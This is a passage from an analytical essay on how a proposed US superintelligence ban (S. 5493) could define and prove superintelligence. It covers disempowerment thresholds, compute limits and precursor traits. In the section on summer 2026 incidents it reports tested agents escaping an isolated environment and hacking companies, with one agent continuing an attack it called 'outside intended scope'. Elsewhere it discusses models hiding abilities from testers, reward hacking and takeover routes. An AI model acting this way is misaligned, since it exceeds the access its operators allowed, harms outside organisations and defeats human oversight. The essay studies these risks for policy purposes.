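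The broadly superhuman system meets the breadth threshold however securely its owner confines it, but it does not meet the disempowerment threshold if only its present access counts. A system with no means of acting would be useless, though, because nobody could read its answers. If people can read its answers, it can persuade them and write programs that they run. Its owner would also have strong commercial reasons to give it more access. The breadth threshold classifies this system better, at least for anyone who thinks confinement is unlikely to last.

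The mediocre system shows how the disempowerment threshold can also be too broad. Such a system might be worse than most adults at nearly everything, but with authority over a nuclear arsenal, it could launch all the missiles. The threshold arguably covers it, if authority counts as a capability and a nuclear war would destroy "humanity" despite leaving some survivors. The law should forbid this arrangement, but it would be odd to call the model superintelligent when an identical copy might be answering billing questions for a gas company. A rule against giving any AI authority to launch nuclear weapons would address the danger without requiring anyone to measure intelligence.

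The million copies are the hardest case. Each copy is only as capable as a person, so a court that looked at them one at a time would find that neither threshold applied. But copies that never sleep work 168 hours a week, compared with 40 for a full-time employee, so a million of them do the work of 4.2 million people even if they think no faster. Together they would outperform any one person at most tasks that a team can share, but not humanity as a whole, so they satisfy "exceeds" only if the comparator is an individual.

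It is less certain whether the copies could also disempower humanity. Many countries have larger workforces, but the copies could all share one aim, and all acquire a new skill as soon as one of them had learned it. Given enough access, they might well succeed, even if no single copy is impressive. The law should therefore count copies that cooperate towards a common goal as one system. It shouldn't count every copy that a company runs, because copies answering unrelated questions for a million customers aren't working together.

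### The objection that the ban comes too late

In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, the lawyer Katalina criticises proposals to ban whatever AI "could lead to human extinction". The post argues that a rule defined only by its final outcome can't apply until that outcome has happened, and that nobody would be left to enforce it after extinction. The objection also applies to disempowerment, since people who had lost control of their future would also have lost control of the courts.

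Katalina points out that other laws apply earlier. Under European data protection law, regulators can fine a company for poor security even if nobody has deliberately broken in. Under US export controls, supplying restricted software without a licence is an offence whatever the supplier intended. Katalina argues that a ban on dangerous AI should likewise prohibit the specific capabilities that make a catastrophe possible.

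An AI system could have the ability to disempower humanity without having used it. Because S. 5493 refers to "capabilities", a developer could break the law by building a system that had never harmed anyone. Similarly, a country can make it a crime to build a bomb without waiting for an explosion. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders makes a similar comparison, saying that the bill's maximum prison sentence of 20 years resembles existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

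Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill appears to ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. That description is accurate, but the objection is weak when the harm is the loss of human control. Nobody could put that right afterwards, whereas a government can compensate the victims of a faulty toaster.

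So the reply works much better for timing than for proof. A court can accept that a nuclear bomb would explode without setting it off, because physicists understand these bombs and governments have exploded more than two thousand of them. No AI has ever disempowered humanity, so a court would have no earlier case to compare with a new system. The most convincing evidence that a system had the ability would be a successful takeover. Prosecutors would have to rely on smaller abilities, such as breaking into secure computers or earning money without help, and argue that together they were enough. That is close to what Katalina recommends, except that the judge would assemble the list of abilities at trial instead of the legislature writing it beforehand.

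Katalina's model for such a list is nuclear arms control, with figures such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. The first two figures are the amounts that international inspectors aim to detect, and no treaty bans those exact quantities. Still, the disempowerment threshold has no equivalent to a fixed weight, which is the same in every laboratory and every year, whatever defences other people have. The capabilities that Katalina offers as illustrations, including autonomous replication and systematic deception, are closer to "plan and execute" than to a weight. They would still be easier to prove than an ability to disempower humanity, because a system can copy itself to another computer in a test without disempowering anyone.

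Katalina also worries that companies will find ways around a vague ban, as multinationals do with tax. She expects an AI ban to resemble the European Union's AI Act, which restricts selling and using certain systems but lets companies build them internally, and which relies mainly on fines. S. 5493 instead bans development and threatens prison. The threat of prison gives executives a stronger reason than a fine to stay well away from the threshold, and gives their lawyers a stronger reason to argue that "sufficient capabilities" is too vague to enforce.

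## Whether superintelligence is an unfalsifiable concept

Some critics say that nobody could establish whether a system is superintelligent, and that a ban would therefore be unenforceable. They often call the idea "unfalsifiable", a term from the philosophy of science. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. "This bridge can carry 40 tonnes" is falsifiable, because it would be shown wrong if the bridge collapsed under a 39-tonne lorry. "Everything happens for a reason" is unfalsifiable, because a believer can say that the reason for any event is still hidden.

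Other claims are falsifiable in principle but not in practice. One example is the claim that London had an even number of sparrows on the day the Great Fire began. A careful enough observer could have counted them then, but nobody can check now. Such claims may well be true, but they are useless in court because a prosecutor can't prove them and a defendant can't refute them.

### Who makes the charge

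Forkast, a news site, reports that an article on Science.org calls the definition of superintelligence "hypothetical and unfalsifiable". In Forkast's view, this would make the Sanders-Casar bill hard to enforce.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes the fullest version of the charge, but against a different target, the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The book argues that AI trained with current methods will end up with goals alien to ours and, once it is more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and his co-authors, of the AI company Mechanize, reply that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligent systems but none about earlier ones. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand that somebody build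 a hostile superintelligence as proof, but they want predictions about systems that people can already study. They also have a stake in the argument, since their critics say that Mechanize's work will destroy the world.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a similar complaint in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* when he asked, "What is the testable hypothesis?" He reportedly wrote the essay because he thought a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks his argument into three premises: untestable claims are religious speculation, extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof, and the claim that AI will destroy humanity is both untestable and extraordinary. This is a reasonable argument that the claim isn't established science, but governments sometimes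 have to act before the science is settled. Andreessen also thinks the fear contradicts itself, because it involves an AI able to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug could derail it. This fits badly with his complaint that the claim is untestable, because logic can refute a claim that contradicts itself.

Other critics object that the terms are too vague to study. In Popular Science's *What happens if AI grows smarter than humans?*, the computer scientist Sameer Singh says that AGI and the singularity are hard to study empirically because they have no consistent definition. Tech Policy Press' *What happens when superintelligence doesn't appear in a few months* contrasts superintelligence with fusion power, arguing that nobody knows how to measure superintelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which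 LeCun co-wrote, calls AGI a flawed concept even in its most coherent form and questions whether humans are truly general. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Adams (2026) blames the word "intelligence" and prefers to reason from computational complexity, the mathematical study of how difficult problems are to compute. His objection applies less to the disempowerment threshold, because the clause in S. 5493 refers to capabilities and never mentions intelligence.

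Critics of the 2026 bans say much the same. Raus (2026) writes in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* that no technical, scientific or legal definition can determine when a model has become superintelligent. His next sentence defines superintelligence as the moment when AI surpasses the mental abilities of the smartest people alive, so he presumably means that nobody has agreed on a test for it.

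The city council of Bloomington, Indiana, banned AGI in November 2026. The ban covers technology capable of "vastly outperforming any human" and improving itself. Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026) reports that Dave Rollo, the councillor who wrote the ban, accepts that the city can't enforce it yet because experts disagree about the threshold. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, compared it to an ordinance against drugs that are "too strong" and asked, "How will we know?"

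Cate's ordinance would be vague but not unfalsifiable, because a chemist can measure a drug's strength and the council could fix the law by setting a maximum dose. If superintelligence were unfalsifiable, setting a number wouldn't help. Indiana Public Media also counts Cate among the experts who say AI has already reached the threshold, which would be an odd view if he thought superintelligence couldn't be detected. He may mean only that AI already meets some of the looser definitions.

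### Definition, arrival and catastrophe

Strictly speaking, a definition can't be falsifiable, because it can't be true or false. "A unicorn is a horse with one horn" is a good definition even though there are no unicorns, because anyone who sees a horse can check whether it is a unicorn. A ban on superintelligence requires a definition that people can check an AI system against in the same way.

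*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a critic, Fearon, who asks how we can "constructively define" something that, by hypothesis, we can't yet conceive of. The paper replies that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. That is a good reason to worry about superintelligence, but it doesn't explain how to define it. A better answer is that a law can define something by its effect, as the disempowerment threshold does. A medieval king who had never heard of microbes could still have made it a crime to spread plague deliberately.

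Predictions that superintelligence will arrive are falsifiable only if they include a date and a test. Popular Science recounts that in 1993 the novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that within 30 years people would have the technology to create an intelligence greater than their own. Nobody had built one by 2023, although a defender could say that the technology existed and just needed more work. A post on Yoshua Bengio's blog, *Superintelligence*, quotes a press forecast that AI will be "a billion times smarter than the human brain" by mid-century, and says that the best researchers can't seriously make such predictions. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Meta's Alexandr Wang on a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter" than humans. Nobody could refute either claim without first choosing a unit of smartness.

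A ban doesn't depend on any of these forecasts. If superintelligence is impossible, nobody will break the law against it, although developers may still spend money proving that they comply.

Predictions of catastrophe are harder to test. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10–20%, Common Dreams reports. Humanity's survival would not prove him wrong, because his estimate already makes survival more likely. People can check a weather forecaster's 20% chance of rain by counting how often it rains on a hundred such days, but they can't check an extinction estimate this way because humanity can go extinct only once.

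The criticism by Barnett and colleagues is strongest on the question of hidden motives. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the friendliness of today's chatbots as weak evidence about their goals, because companies train them to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by this reasoning, a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone. The comparison is a little unfair, since the colleague, unlike a chatbot, wasn't trained to seem friendly. But they are right that a claim about a hidden motive needs some evidence of its own.

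Barnett and his co-authors also argue that the theory's predictions have failed. Yudkowsky and Soares cite bad behaviour, such as blackmail in tests and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler", as signs of alien drives, but Barnett and his co-authors consider all of it distinctly human. They add that the theory would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely, if ever, catch them doing so. But if the theory's predictions have failed, it is falsifiable. Their better complaint is that the theory's defenders have explained each new observation after the fact and never said in advance what would count against the theory.

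Even if all of this is correct, it doesn't affect the definition in S. 5493, which doesn't mention motives. It would weaken the sponsors' reasons for wanting a ban, but a regulator could still ask whether a system is able to disempower people.

### The case against the disempowerment threshold

The charge of unfalsifiability is fairly easy to answer for the breadth threshold. Once lawmakers have fixed the comparator, the domains and the margin, anyone can check a system's score to see whether it meets the threshold. The charge is much harder to answer for the disempowerment threshold.

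If every failed test can be explained away, no result can show that a model is unable to disempower humanity. Suppose a regulator says that a new model could do this and its developer disagrees. Nobody can run the full test, because the model would have to disempower humanity to pass. They agree on a smaller test, and the model fails. The regulator says that the testers gave it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. The testers correct these problems, and the model fails again. The regulator then says that the model recognised the test and hid what it could do.

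The developer can do the same thing in reverse. If the model passes a hacking test, the developer can reply that real governments have better defences than the test did, and that hacking is only one part of a takeover. The developer could make this kind of reply to any result short of an actual takeover.

The regulator's excuses are often true, which makes the problem serious. Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness than with the other, so a tester who used only the weaker one would have badly underestimated it. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, and if they then behave differently, the results are a poor guide to what they will do elsewhere. A rule forbidding such excuses would be easy to apply but would sometimes clear a dangerous system.

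### Inferring an ability from its parts

Engineers often estimate dangers they have never triggered. They estimate the chance of a reactor meltdown by measuring how often each part fails and combining the figures. If a pump fails once in a hundred uses and its backup also fails once in a hundred, both will fail together once in 10,000 uses, provided that nothing such as a flood disables both at once. Similarly, a chemist can work out how powerful a tonne of explosive is by testing a few grams.

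These methods rely on well-tested theories of how the parts combine, and AI has no such theory. Nobody knows how good a system must be at persuasion, hacking and planning before it could take over a country. But a regulator can still estimate an upper limit on the chance of a takeover, because a plan can't succeed more often than its hardest necessary step. If a takeover requires a system to keep running after its owner tries to switch it off, and it manages this in only 2% of realistic trials, its chance of taking over is at most 2%, whatever its other abilities. This holds even if the steps aren't independent.

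Proving that a system does have the ability is much harder. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and the system succeeds at each one 99% of the time. The whole plan must succeed at least 80% of the time, since the chances of failure add up to no more than 20%. If the system succeeds at each step only 95% of the time, the chances of failure could add up to 100%, so the tests don't guarantee that the plan will ever succeed. Component tests can therefore show quite convincingly that a weak system lacks the ability, but they can prove that a system has it only if the system is almost perfect at every step.

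The weak point in this reasoning is the claim that a particular capability is necessary. A system that can't resist being switched off might still persuade its owner to leave it on. Testers can only rule out the routes to power that they have thought of, and a superintelligence might well think of others.

Barnett and his co-authors unintentionally support this reply. They argue that there is a large continuum between an agent with no power and one that could easily take over the world, and they place Microsoft somewhere in the middle because it would be hard to shut down but couldn't wipe out humanity. If they can place Microsoft on that scale, the concept of being able to disempower humanity isn't meaningless, and a regulator could try to place an AI system on the same scale.

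Evaluators have already begun to use partial evidence in this way. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes plans for regular assessments of the risk that people lose control of frontier AI. These assessments would draw on capability tests, real-world effects, extrapolation and information from the companies, and would cover each company as a whole instead of one model at a time. Assessing whole companies suits the disempowerment threshold, which depends on how many copies of a model a company runs and what it gives them access to. METR's *Featured Research* page states that METR accepts no payment for this work, but it relies on companies for access, so it may find it hard to insist on a test that a company dislikes.

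Official bodies also treat loss of control as a real possibility. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, quotes a December 2025 report by the UK's AI Security Institute, which warned that the worst case was a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems". He also cites the International AI Safety Report on scenarios in which AI operates outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. These warnings about what could happen are good reasons to study the threshold, but they don't show how close any particular system is to reaching it.

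### How much a failed test should count

A regulator can allow for poor elicitation and concealment and still treat a failed test as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Suppose there is a 10% chance before the test that the model has the ability, and that a model with the ability would fail 30% of the time, while one without it would always fail. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops from 10% to about 3% (0.03 ÷ 0.93).

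If a capable model would fail the test 90% of the time, a failure lowers the chance that the model is capable only from 10% to about 9%. The chance stays at 10% only if a capable model would always fail, in which case the test was worthless. So the excuse is legitimate as long as the regulator estimates how often a capable model would fail before seeing the result.

Testers could estimate that figure by training a model to have an ability and hide it, then counting how often their methods uncover it. The estimate would probably be too optimistic for a superintelligence, which could be better at hiding abilities than any model the testers had trained. A regulator who used that reason to dismiss every test that found no hidden ability would again be making an unfalsifiable claim.

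### Safety cases and the burden of proof

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The developer writes it and somebody else checks it for flaws. The developer has to show that a model couldn't disempower humanity, or that its safeguards would stop it, so the regulator doesn't have to prove that the model could.

METR (2026) provides an example of how such an argument can fail. METR reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic produced in February and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and question framing, and because earlier research has shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. METR also thought the argument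 didn't account for the possibility of a substantial acceleration in AI research.

Readers could see that the argument was weak without waiting for a catastrophe. Anthropic's conclusion may still have been correct, but a regulator with the power to withhold permission could have sent the report back and asked for better evidence.

Shifting the burden of proof to the developer decides who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, but it doesn't make the underlying claim easier to test. A developer can easily meet the burden for a weak model by showing that it fails at some necessary step. But if nobody knows how to show that a very capable model is safe, the developer will always lose, and the rule is in effect a ban on very capable models. Supporters of a ban may be happy with that, but they should defend the ban openly.

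Safety cases also suit a licence better than a criminal charge, since American prosecutors normally have to prove guilt. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the Sanders-Casar bill would pause advanced AI development until a new agency had set up safety rules and a model review process. That review could require a safety case, even if a prosecutor would still have to prove that a banned system met the definition.

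### What would change people's minds

An open letter of October 2025 asked for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and a scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. Surveys could show whether both conditions held, so the signatories have named an observation that would end the ban. But they don't specify what evidence the scientists should base their consensus on. Miotti, who runs ControlAI, offers no condition for ending a ban in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. He argues that merely slowing development would do nothing about the threat.

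A reader who replied to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, objected to accepting only empirical evidence. The objection is partly fair, because people relied on reasoning when they rightly worried about nuclear war before anyone had fought one. But they could check the physics in that reasoning piece by piece, whereas much of the argument about AI's future goals rests on an analogy with evolution that Barnett and his co-authors dispute.

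The sceptics' claims should be falsifiable too. Barnett and his co-authors predict that developers will keep making AI safer by releasing it, noticing problems and fixing them, as they did from GPT-1 to GPT-5. The clearest refutation would be a system that hid a fatal problem until it was too powerful to correct, but by then nobody could use the evidence. Their theory therefore shares some of the unfalsifiability they criticise in Yudkowsky's.

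### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to MeriTalk, OpenAI later acknowledged that the models had also accessed four other publicly available services. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests, and Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company.

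The OpenAI case involved more than a thousand agents. The Blaze's *Can this new Bernie Sanders bill stop 'superintelligence'?* (2026), citing Axios, reports that the agents gave one another roles and drew up rules for managing themselves. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that they should continue, because the task was impossible and its peers were already doing it. This suggests the agents were still trying to complete the task OpenAI had set them.

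These incidents show that current systems can coordinate in large numbers, act far outside what their operators allow and get into a real company's computers, so a developer can no longer call those abilities hypothetical. They also make it harder to argue that a system is harmless because it has no internet access, since OpenAI believed these agents had none. Meta's case is weaker evidence on this point because a mistake in the test's configuration had given its model internet access. The incident shows that the model could hack, but not that it could escape.

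None of this comes close to the disempowerment threshold. Breaking into a company is very different from defeating governments that know they are under attack. People also discovered what the agents had done and moved to contain them. Miotti defines superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems that can outcompete humanity and that no human can control. OpenAI's agents were a swarm, but they didn't meet the rest of his definition. The incidents are more relevant to the precursor traits in S. 5493, which, as Reason notes, include circumventing restrictions to hack into computers.

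The agents' motives make little difference under the bill, but they matter to the dispute about catastrophe, where the incidents fit both theories. Yudkowsky and Soares can cite them as AI pursuing goals that nobody intended. Barnett and his co-authors can call them an extreme case of reward hacking, in which a system games the measure of its success, a risk they had already listed among the most plausible. Later models could help decide between the theories. If developers fix this behaviour and it stays rare as systems become more capable, Barnett and his co-authors will look right. If it keeps returning in forms that developers didn't anticipate, Yudkowsky and Soares will have the better case, and people could observe that well before any system was able to take over.

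## Precursor traits, computing power and other substitute thresholds

Police who stop a driver measure the alcohol in the driver's breath rather than judge how well that person would have driven home. The test takes a minute and gives a number. The limit catches some people who would have got home safely and misses some who are dangerous, but under a law against "driving too drunk to be safe", people would argue over what counts as safe in every case.

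A substitute threshold is a limit on a measurable quantity that a law regulates in place of the property that matters, as drunk-driving laws use breath alcohol in place of impairment. Drafters have good reasons to want one for superintelligence, because comparing a system with humans in most domains is slow and nobody can safely test whether it could disempower humanity. A law also has to work before the first superintelligence exists, and a substitute may appear earlier than superintelligence does.

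AI companies may change a substitute measure, such as computing power, without changing the capability it is meant to indicate. They can do this more easily than a drunk driver can alter a breath test, because they have months to plan and employ people who are good at getting the same result from different inputs.

### The six precursor traits

S. 5493 bans superintelligence and, according to Reason, also targets "precursor" traits that "could lead to" it. The bill names six such traits and prohibits anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any of them. The ban also covers systems that a company uses only internally.

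Together, Reason and Roll Call name five of the six traits. The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands. In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, Sanders's office gave that as an example of the "dangerous abilities" the bill would outlaw. The right-hand column below gives an ordinary program that each trait might cover if a court read it literally.

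| Trait | Why it worries the sponsors' side | Ordinary program it might cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | AI could build better AI | software that tunes a model's settings overnight |
| Circumventing restrictions to hack into computers | a system could escape or gain resources | a security firm's testing tool |
| "Uplift" in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | one attack could kill millions | a very good chemistry tutor |
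| Deceiving humans | a system could hide what it can do | a poker program that bluffs |
| Modifying its own functions | a system could remove its safeguards | a spam filter that retrains itself |
| Subverting shutdown commands (probable) | nobody could stop it | a tool that restarts crashed servers |

The words "could lead to" might widen the list or narrow it. If the six traits are only examples, anything else that could lead to superintelligence is illegal too. That might include a better memory or a cheaper training method, since "could" sets no minimum probability. If the list is complete, the words may mean that a listed trait counts only when it could plausibly lead to superintelligence, which would exclude the poker program. Either way, the bill at least names some specific capabilities, as Katalina recommended.

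The weapons trait isn't really a sign of superintelligence, because a narrow tool for designing pathogens is dangerous without being close to general intelligence, and developing it further wouldn't bring it closer. But including the trait lets the bill cover such tools, which its main definition misses.

The ban on possession is a problem for testers because a developer often learns what a model can do only by testing it after training, and by then the developer possesses a system that displays the trait. A company might respond by testing less, but the bill also punishes recklessness, so deliberate ignorance might not protect it. Safety researchers who keep a deceptive model to study it would have the same problem. The sponsors seem to have expected some of this. According to their release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate, the new department would "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities",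 which makes sense only if some models have those capabilities and the department lets their owners repair them.

### The complaint that the ban covers today's models

Reason argues that the sponsors have already conceded that existing AI would be illegal. In their 23 September release, the sponsors state that models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both descriptions match listed traits, and one trait is enough to make a model illegal.

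A court might well accept that a system "automates" AI research when it does only part of the work, because people say that a washing machine automates laundry even though somebody still has to fold the shirts. A defender of the bill could argue that the word means automating all of the research, from choosing a question to training the finished model. No known system does that.

The hacking trait is harder to dismiss, because a prosecutor could cite the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents without relying on the press release. So Reason is right that the ban would cover some of the leading models of 2026.

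Whether this is a flaw depends on what the sponsors wanted, and Casar appears to have wanted it. He said in the release that the bill would "immediately halt" other dangerous capabilities, including "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". Roll Call reports that he also told reporters the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. These views are consistent if most useful products lack the traits. But companies sell the same general models for medicine, office work and programming, and a model that is good at finding flaws in code is also good at exploiting them. Unless developers can remove the dangerous abilities and leave the rest, the ban would take away many products that Casar wants to keep.

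### Evidence on the automation of AI research

Of the six traits, automating AI research has the clearest connection with superintelligence. Forethought, a research group, argues that soon after AI can do this research by itself, a company could run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Each improvement in AI would then speed up further research, without waiting for new factories. The process could still slow down if the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than the automated researchers' ability to find them.

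The best public evidence on how far this has gone is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

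One basis for this estimate is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that since October 2025 the scores have risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. However, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that different ways of analysing the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. The tests also favour tasks with clear answers, so they may overstate how much the models have improved at messier work.

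METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, and it is very unsure of that figure too. On the simplest reading, if the pace went from 1 to 2, then 0.8 of the increase came from AI, and AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8. Applying the same share to METR's whole range gives:

- at the low end, 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 1.24
- at the high end, 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6

A 160% gain would probably count as AI "greatly" accelerating research, while a 24% gain probably would not. An evaluator with eleven weeks of unusual access therefore couldn't determine whether Anthropic's models have this trait.

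Anthropic's employees gave a much higher estimate in informal polls on the company's Slack, where they said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, as it had an earlier staff survey, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain can differ from the company's. The two figures may still be compatible, because AI doesn't speed up every part of the work equally. Suppose half the time needed to build a model goes on work that AI speeds up twelvefold, and half goes on waiting for computers to finish. The whole job then takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.54 of the original time, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast.

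Staff told METR that AI still mainly assists people with this work, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. According to his statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

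The companies' own measures also suggest that progress is fast but still depends on people. On Anthropic's automation index, the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, but Anthropic's own models made the ratings. In September OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks of a few days while people set the priorities. But OpenAI's agents failed about two thirds of the internal tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

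Even with perfect figures, a lawyer would still have to ask which baseline the trait's wording implies and what counts as a system. METR compared late 2026 with a period in which researchers already used AI, so its estimate is lower than a comparison with no AI would give. If regulators kept moving the baseline forward, they might never find that a new system greatly accelerated research. METR also measured a whole company, with its staff, several models and a vast supply of chips, whereas the ban applies to a system. One of those models might hardly speed up research at a start-up with few chips.

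A regulator would also need to see the data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. That is a fair argument against publishing them, but not against showing them to a government inspector. METR had access because Anthropic invited it, but an inspector enforcing the ban could not rely on being invited.

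### Casar's narrower bill

The day after METR's report, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. Reason reports that he then proposed a "skinny bill" on that subject alone in a podcast interview released on 11 November. He called it a priority for the new Congress and thought it might attract Republicans. The bill's prospects have improved since the autumn because Democrats won both chambers in the midterms, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. President Trump could still veto it.

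When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to S. 5493. Reason notes that the term appears only once in that bill and is not defined. The skinny bill would need a definition, and the obvious ones are bad. Common Dreams explains the term as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Under that definition, a company could avoid the ban by paying one employee to approve each step. If the definition instead covered any AI assistance, the bill would ban what programmers at these companies do every day.

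Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes the suggestion, which is part of his outline of 30 November. Compliance could be checked by comparing dates, without measuring automation, provided that the company kept honest records of what its models did.

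According to METR's report, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August–September and one in September–October. With a wait of 60 to 90 days before use, the July model could have contributed little or nothing to the second model and would have become available at about the time the third was finishing. Older models could have kept helping throughout, so the wait would have slowed the cycle of models helping to build new ones, but not stopped it. Casar replied that AI too powerful for humans to control needs a ban. Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, so more precise wording wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

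### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetical operations that computers perform to train a model. Engineers can estimate it before they start. For each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training text), training takes about six operations. Two go into making a prediction and four into working out how to adjust the parameter. This gives a rule of thumb:

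C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

| Text | Operations | What happens above that number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | the developer must publish safety information |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | regulators presume systemic risk, which brings extra duties |
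| S. 5493, as Landes describes it | 10²⁵ | the pause on advanced AI applies |
| Draft international agreement | 10²⁴ | nobody may train the model |

The model in the example would fall just under the European figure of 10²⁵ and well over the limit in the draft agreement. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would put it over the European figure, though its users would hardly notice the difference. The EU AI Act sensibly lets a company argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk despite its size, and lets the European Commission apply the duties to a smaller model that does. A criminal ban with a fixed number wouldn't allow for such exceptions.

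Compute is a reasonable guide to general ability. Models trained with more of it predict text better, in a fairly regular way, and models that predict text better tend to do better at most other tasks. But compute is a poor guide to any particular ability, and it does not indicate what access the owner will give the model. The 10²⁵ threshold is also low. Outside estimates suggest that GPT-4, released in 2023, was trained with about twice that much compute, and it scored only 27% on the AGI scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. The threshold may be defensible as a trigger for a temporary pause, but it would make no sense as a definition of superintelligence.

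Better training methods weaken a compute limit every year. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability halves annually. After three years, a company could stay under a limit of 10²⁵ operations and get a model that would once have taken 8 × 10²⁵. To keep the same abilities out of reach, lawmakers would have to lower the limit to 1.25 × 10²⁴. American officials kept raising their limit on computer exports in the 1990s, but lawmakers would have to keep lowering an AI limit, which is politically harder because each cut would outlaw training runs that were legal the year before.

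METR's assessment suggests that this isn't a distant problem. METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. A forecast based on the company's compute, using the relationship between compute and progress that held before October 2025, would have predicted roughly half the improvement that METR estimates.

Developers can also get around the limit by using more computation at run time, because a model's extra attempts at a problem don't count as training. They can then train their next model on the successful answers. Drafters could close this route by counting the operations used to produce this training data. They would also have to deal with developers splitting a system into smaller models. Ten specialised models at 9 × 10²⁴ operations each would all be under the European figure, even if a simple program combined them into one product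 that had used 9 × 10²⁵.

Supporters of compute limits know about these weaknesses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025) says that its draft agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but that advances in capabilities or development methods could make it less effective. The strongest argument for compute limits is that large training runs need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which are much harder to hide than a new idea.

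### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, would focus on systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, because on his view the danger comes from having all three at once. Autonomy means acting without supervision, generality means handling many kinds of task, and intelligence here means doing them well. AlphaFold predicts protein structures better than any person, but it is narrow and runs only when instructed. A robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous but raises little concern.

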